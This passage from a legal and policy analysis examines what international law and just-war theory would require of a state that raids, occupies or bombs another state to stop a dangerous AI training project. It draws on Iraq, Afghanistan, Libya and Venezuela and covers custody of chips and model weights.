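The law of armed conflict limits what State A may keep. Equipment that State B's army used for military operations becomes State A's property on capture, but a private company's chips generally do not. An occupying army may take some privately owned equipment, such as communications gear and war material, but must return it and pay compensation when peace comes. If the raid itself was illegal, State A must give everything back unless the Security Council orders otherwise.

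A neutral state would be a better custodian of the chips. It could keep them sealed and switched off until the two governments or the Council decided who should have them. Inspectors could check each chip's serial number against the company's purchase records.

The weights are harder to deal with because destroying them would destroy the best evidence of whether the model was dangerous, which State B would want for its claim. One solution is to keep a single encrypted copy and split the key among five governments so that at least three must cooperate to open it. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. A government that believed the model could kill everyone would object to keeping any copy, since someone might steal it or three governments might decide to use it. It could agree to keep only the test results and training logs, which would be weaker evidence but much less dangerous.

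Neither state should certify on its own that the project has ended. State A might declare success too early or look for reasons to prolong its intervention, and State B might hide what remains of the project. A better model is the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons in 2014, when an American crew destroyed about 600 tonnes of chemicals on a ship in the Mediterranean while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checked the work. No such organisation exists for AI, so the Security Council or the two governments would have to appoint an inspection team, preferably from countries with no frontier developers of their own.

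The team could count chips, read logs, question engineers and watch other large data centres in State B, but it could not prove that nobody had kept a copy of the model. Even if it accounted for 99 per cent of the chips, the 100 still missing could run six copies of a model the size of the largest Llama 3. An honest certificate would state that the team had found no large training run and give a date for the next inspection.

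### When soldiers at a data centre become occupiers

Removing the chips would keep State A's troops on the ground for some time. Ten thousand H100s normally sit in 1,250 servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms each. If 20 teams each took 20 minutes per server, the job would take about 21 hours. Resistance or breakdowns could extend it to several days. The servers would weigh about 160 tonnes in total and fill at least three large transport aircraft.

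Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, territory is occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army". The occupation covers only the area where the army has established that authority and can exercise it. The article sets no minimum size or length of time, so a few square kilometres around a data centre could qualify.

Pearce's *A Binary in Crisis* sets out the guidelines that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used to decide whether an army occupied an area. They include whether the army can replace the local authorities, whether the enemy's forces have surrendered or withdrawn, whether the army has enough troops there or can send them within a reasonable time, and whether it has set up a temporary administration. An area where the two sides are still fighting is not occupied, though scattered resistance does not prevent an occupation.

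Troops who fight their way in, pull out the servers under fire and leave by morning are raiders, not occupiers. That changes if State B's forces withdraw and State A's officers set up checkpoints and tell people in the nearby town when they may use the roads. In 2004 a claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia said that the rules on occupation should apply where an army controls an area without combat, even for a few days. It added that an army that is there so briefly and expects to fight again cannot reasonably carry out all of an occupier's duties. State A would have to keep the town's clinic supplied, for example, but not reopen its schools.

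The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians, has detailed rules on when an army may intern them and how it must treat them, but these rules might not cover the data centre's staff. EJIL:Talk!'s *GC IV* describes the view that the rules do not apply during an invasion, before an occupation has begun. On that view, State A's troops could lock up 40 engineers for two days without following the Convention's procedures. They might also fly the chief scientist to State A for questioning, which the Convention forbids in occupied territory.

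The Red Cross's 1958 commentary took the opposite view, that there is no intermediate period between invasion and occupation in the treatment of civilians. That is the better rule for a raid, because the engineers depend on the soldiers for food, water and safety from the moment of their capture, and an army should not be able to avoid its duties to them by planning to leave quickly.

### An occupier's duties after an overthrow

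If State A's army removes State B's government and stays, it has to do part of that government's job. Article 43 of the Hague Regulations requires it to restore and ensure public order and civil life as far as possible, and to respect the laws in force unless "absolutely prevented" from doing so. It must therefore stop looters even if they are no threat to its own soldiers. The Fourth Geneva Convention adds more specific duties:

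- **Food and medicine.** The occupier must ensure supplies to the fullest extent of its means, and bring them in if the country does not have enough.
- **Health.** It must keep hospitals, public health services and hygiene going, in cooperation with the local authorities.
- **Relief.** If the population is still short of supplies, it must agree to relief from other states or humanitarian organisations and help it through.
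- **Courts and laws.** Criminal law stays in force, except where it threatens the occupier's security or prevents it from applying the Convention.
- **People.** It may not deport civilians from the territory or move its own civilians in.

These duties apply whether or not the invasion was legal. They can also make an unlawful invasion more expensive. In the Congo case, the ICJ found that Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri and therefore had to prove that a particular injury there had not resulted from its failures as an occupier, even if another armed group had inflicted it.

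State A could probably ban large training runs while it occupied the country. The Convention allows an occupier to make new rules that are essential for its security, and a ban would be easy to defend if State B's army had attacked with a model trained there. But the next government could repeal the ban as soon as it took power. State A could not make the captured engineers work on its own military AI, because the Convention forbids an occupier to force civilians to do work that would involve them in military operations.

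### Iraq and Resolution 1483

The United States and Britain failed to keep public order, an occupier's most basic task, within days of reaching Baghdad in April 2003. Looters stripped ministries, hospitals and the national museum while American soldiers looked on, often because there were too few of them or they had no orders to intervene.

On 8 May the two governments wrote to the UN Security Council about their role. Two weeks later the Council adopted *Resolution 1483* (2003) by 14 votes to none, with Syria not taking part. The resolution recognised the two states' responsibilities as occupying powers and called on them to comply with the Geneva Conventions and the Hague Regulations. It did not retrospectively approve the invasion.

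The resolution also ended most sanctions and put Iraq's oil income into a Development Fund, which the occupiers could spend on relief, reconstruction and other Iraqi needs. An international board was to audit the fund, according to UN News' *Security Council approves interim arrangements, UN role in Iraq, lifts sanctions*. France and Russia wanted the UN to have more power over the oil and the rebuilding, RFE/RL reported. The Council set no end date for the occupiers' authority, which was to last until Iraq had an internationally recognised, representative government.

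The occupiers' Coalition Provisional Authority formally handed power to an interim Iraqi government on 28 June 2004. American troops stayed, now with that government's consent and a Security Council mandate. State A could end an occupation in the same way, although other governments would doubt the consent of ministers it had chosen.

### Whether an occupier may remake a country

Besides keeping order, the Authority banned senior members of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath party from public jobs, and in September 2003 it let foreigners own Iraqi companies outright in most industries, which Iraqi law had not allowed. Lawyers call this a transformative occupation, because the occupier tries to change the country's institutions instead of looking after them until it leaves.

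Defenders of such changes say the traditional rules suit a short war between two orderly states. An occupier that had to preserve a dictator's laws would help keep his system in place. It may also have human rights obligations that conflict with those laws. The American lawyer David Scheffer argued in 2003 that the law of occupation was a poor framework for rebuilding Iraq and that a UN mandate should have replaced it.

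The objection to letting an occupier rewrite a country's constitution is that the occupier is a foreign army that nobody there elected. If it may do so because it considers the old constitution bad, a state can invade to spread its own political system. In March 2003, Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, warned Prime Minister Tony Blair that imposing major structural economic reforms in Iraq would be unlawful without the UN Security Council's authority.

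Resolution 1483 can be cited both for and against the occupiers' reforms in Iraq. It called on the occupiers to help create conditions in which Iraqis could freely choose their political future, which is hard to do under a dictator's constitution, but also to obey the rules that protect existing law. On the most reasonable reading, they could prepare elections and repeal laws that stood in the way. Opening the country's industries to foreign buyers went beyond that, and Iraqis could have decided it for themselves a year or two later.

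State A would need a clearer Security Council resolution for an AI project. The resolution could authorise State A to dismantle listed sites and enforce a limit on training until a set date, and leave everything else to State B's next government. Without such a resolution, State A could act against the project for its own security but could not use the occupation to make its preferred AI policy a permanent part of State B's law.

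### What rebuilding cost the United States

Congress created a special inspector general for each of the two largest American reconstruction programmes, in Iraq (SIGIR) and Afghanistan (SIGAR). SIGIR's *Learning From Iraq* (2013) and SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) give the final figures.

| | Iraq | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| American money for reconstruction | About $60 billion | $148.2 billion |
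| Part of it for security forces | More than $25 billion | Nearly $90 billion |
| Estimated losses | At least $8 billion in waste | $26.0–29.2 billion in waste, fraud and abuse |
| Losses as a share of the total | About 13 per cent | 18–20 per cent |

The estimates of waste are uncertain. ABC News' *US May Have Wasted $8 Billion in Effort to Rebuild Iraq* (2013) reported that the State Department called the figure for Iraq "premature" because records were too poor to support an exact number. That is a fair criticism of the figure, but missing records do not excuse the programme. SIGIR also found poor controls over billions of dollars from the Development Fund, which was Iraq's own money.

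Reconstruction in Iraq cost an average of $15 million a day over nine years, enough to have bought the example site's 10,000 chips about every three weeks. At least 719 people died while working on the projects. In Afghanistan, fighting the war cost another $763 billion, and the government the United States had paid to build collapsed in August 2021.

No rule obliges an occupier to build power stations or train an army of hundreds of thousands, so these sums are not a measure of what the law requires. Most of the money went on American policy goals, and the way those goals grew is the more useful warning for State A. SIGAR describes a "relatively contained security mission" against al-Qaeda that quickly became an attempt to build a modern state. An operation to shut down a data centre could grow in the same way if State A removed the government, then needed police to guard the site, and then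 needed a working treasury to pay them.

### Libya after Gaddafi

The law of occupation requires an occupier to stop looting, run hospitals and admit relief. These duties did not apply to the states that bombed Muammar Gaddafi's army in Libya, because NATO had no troops there to occupy the country. NATO ended its operation on 31 October 2011, 11 days after Gaddafi's death.

The states that intervened in Libya did not owe reparation for the war as a whole, since the UN Security Council had authorised force. Human Rights Watch counted 72 civilians killed in eight NATO strikes and called for investigations and compensation. NATO replied that it no longer had a mandate to operate in Libya. According to House of Commons Library figures, Britain spent about £320 million on the bombing and £25 million on rebuilding.

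The law therefore imposes the fewest duties on a state that uses the method most likely to leave nobody in charge. A government that sends soldiers to keep order becomes responsible for food, health and policing, but it avoids those duties if it destroys the same regime from the air and sends no troops. This gives State A a reason to choose air strikes even if they would leave State B's population, and any surviving copy of the model, much less secure.

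Some lawyers would close part of this gap with a functional approach, under which a state has duties for whatever it actually controls, even from a distance. Völkerrechtsblog's *Filling in the Blanks* (2025) discusses it for Gaza, where Israel kept control of the airspace, the coast and most crossings after withdrawing its troops in 2005. Under this approach, if State A controlled State B's airspace, it would have to let relief flights land. But the approach would have added little in Libya, because the problem there after October 2011 was that nobody, including NATO, controlled the ports, the police or the money.

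If State A unlawfully overthrew State B's government with air strikes, State B would at least have a claim for reparation. It could claim for its bombed ministries without much difficulty. It would struggle to recover for a civil war that began three years later, because the ICJ requires a sufficiently direct and certain link between the unlawful act and the harm, and State A would blame the militias.

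### Venezuela in 2026

Some commentators treated Venezuela as occupied because President Trump promised in January 2026 that the United States would "run" the country. A writer in Dawn argued that the Fourth Geneva Convention would apply because American troops had been in Venezuela and the United States intended to govern it. The Center for International Policy's *Illegality without Consequences* referred to "occupation-type administration".

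On the known facts, this stretches Article 42 too far. An announcement does not give an army authority over territory. The troops who captured Nicolás Maduro left with him, and Delcy Rodríguez's government kept control of the ministries, police and courts. It may have followed American wishes out of fear of another attack, but a government under pressure is different from a local administration run by a foreign army. If American officials had directly managed some of its functions, the functional approach would have given them duties for those functions only.

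The United States could still owe reparation. Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) found no justification for the operation in international law. The University of Navarra's *States as protectors and violators of human rights* adds that the Security Council had not authorised it and that the United States had presented no evidence of an armed attack by Venezuela. On that view, the families of the people killed have a strong case. But their own government would normally have to bring the claim, risking its relations with the country that had just removed its president.

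Unlike Libya, Venezuela still had a government that could take responsibility for food, hospitals and order, so the lack of an occupier mattered less there. If State A captured State B's president but left the ministries in place, it would probably have no duty to govern, even if the ministries later collapsed.

### The responsibility to rebuild

People have proposed moral duties to fill this gap. In 2001 an international commission set up by Canada proposed a "responsibility to protect" people from mass atrocities, which included a responsibility to rebuild after any intervention. UN members endorsed the responsibility to protect in 2005 but left out rebuilding, and instead created a commission to advise on peacebuilding. The responsibility to rebuild is therefore a moral claim that no court could enforce against State A.

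Philosophers who write about justice after war disagree about who should rebuild a defeated country and how much the rebuilder may change. Brian Orend argues that a just war must end in a just settlement. The winner should restore the rights that the aggressor violated, seek only limited compensation, put the guilty on trial and, if necessary, help to reform the defeated country's institutions. He cites West Germany and Japan after 1945 as examples of such reform. His theory gives no such role to a state that began an unjust war. If State A had no right to attack, it would owe State B compensation and could not claim a right to reform State B's institutions.

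Gary Bass, an American political scientist, would allow much less. He argued in a 2004 essay that winners should help restore the economy and then leave, and should rebuild a country's political system only if its regime was genocidal, as Nazi Germany's was. Training a dangerous model is not genocide, so under his view State A could remove the chips but would have to leave State B's constitution alone. This fits State A's limited aim well, but it is less helpful if State B's government has already fallen, since somebody must then form a new one.

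The British political theorist James Pattison argues that all states share the duty to rebuild a country after a war and should divide it fairly among them. He rejects the common belief that whoever fought the war should do the rebuilding. The people there may hate the army that bombed them, and another state or the UN may be better at rebuilding. Making the intervening state pay for everything could also discourage it from rescuing people who need help.

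His argument has some force for AI. If a strike saved everyone from a catastrophe, it seems unfair for one state to pay the whole cost. But many governments would deny that the danger had been real, and State A could not reasonably ask them to pay for a war they had opposed. A state that expects others to pay may also be careless about what it destroys. It would be fairer for states to share the costs of an operation that the Security Council had approved, and for a state that acted alone to pay most of its own costs.

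A more basic objection is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Several former officials told SIGAR that American goals in Afghanistan might never have been achievable, whatever the strategy or budget. That is a good reason to reject a duty to turn State B into a prosperous democracy, but it does not excuse State A from paying for a hospital it hit, clearing its bombs or guarding the site until someone else can. A government that cannot afford even those things, or does not know who would govern after an overthrow, has a strong moral reason not to attempt the overthrow.

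| Outcome | Legal duties | Moral claims |
|---|---|---|
| Strike, no troops left behind | Report to the Security Council if claiming self-defence; stop when the need ends; respect medical crews; help to clear explosives if bound by Protocol V; full reparation if the attack was unlawful | Pay civilian victims even if the attack was lawful; publish the evidence; let outsiders verify the result |
| Temporary seizure of a site | The same, plus humane treatment of detained staff; respect for private property; an occupier's duties if the army establishes control, in so far as a short stay allows | Do not use the chips or weights; give them to a neutral custodian |
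| Government removed, troops present | Public order; respect for existing law; food, health and relief; no deportations; full reparation if the invasion was unlawful | Help to restore the economy and leave soon (Bass); reform institutions only after a just war (Orend) |
| Government removed, no troops present | No general duty to govern; reparation if the attack was unlawful, but only for harm with a clear link to it | Help to restore order and secure the project; share the cost among states (Pattison) |
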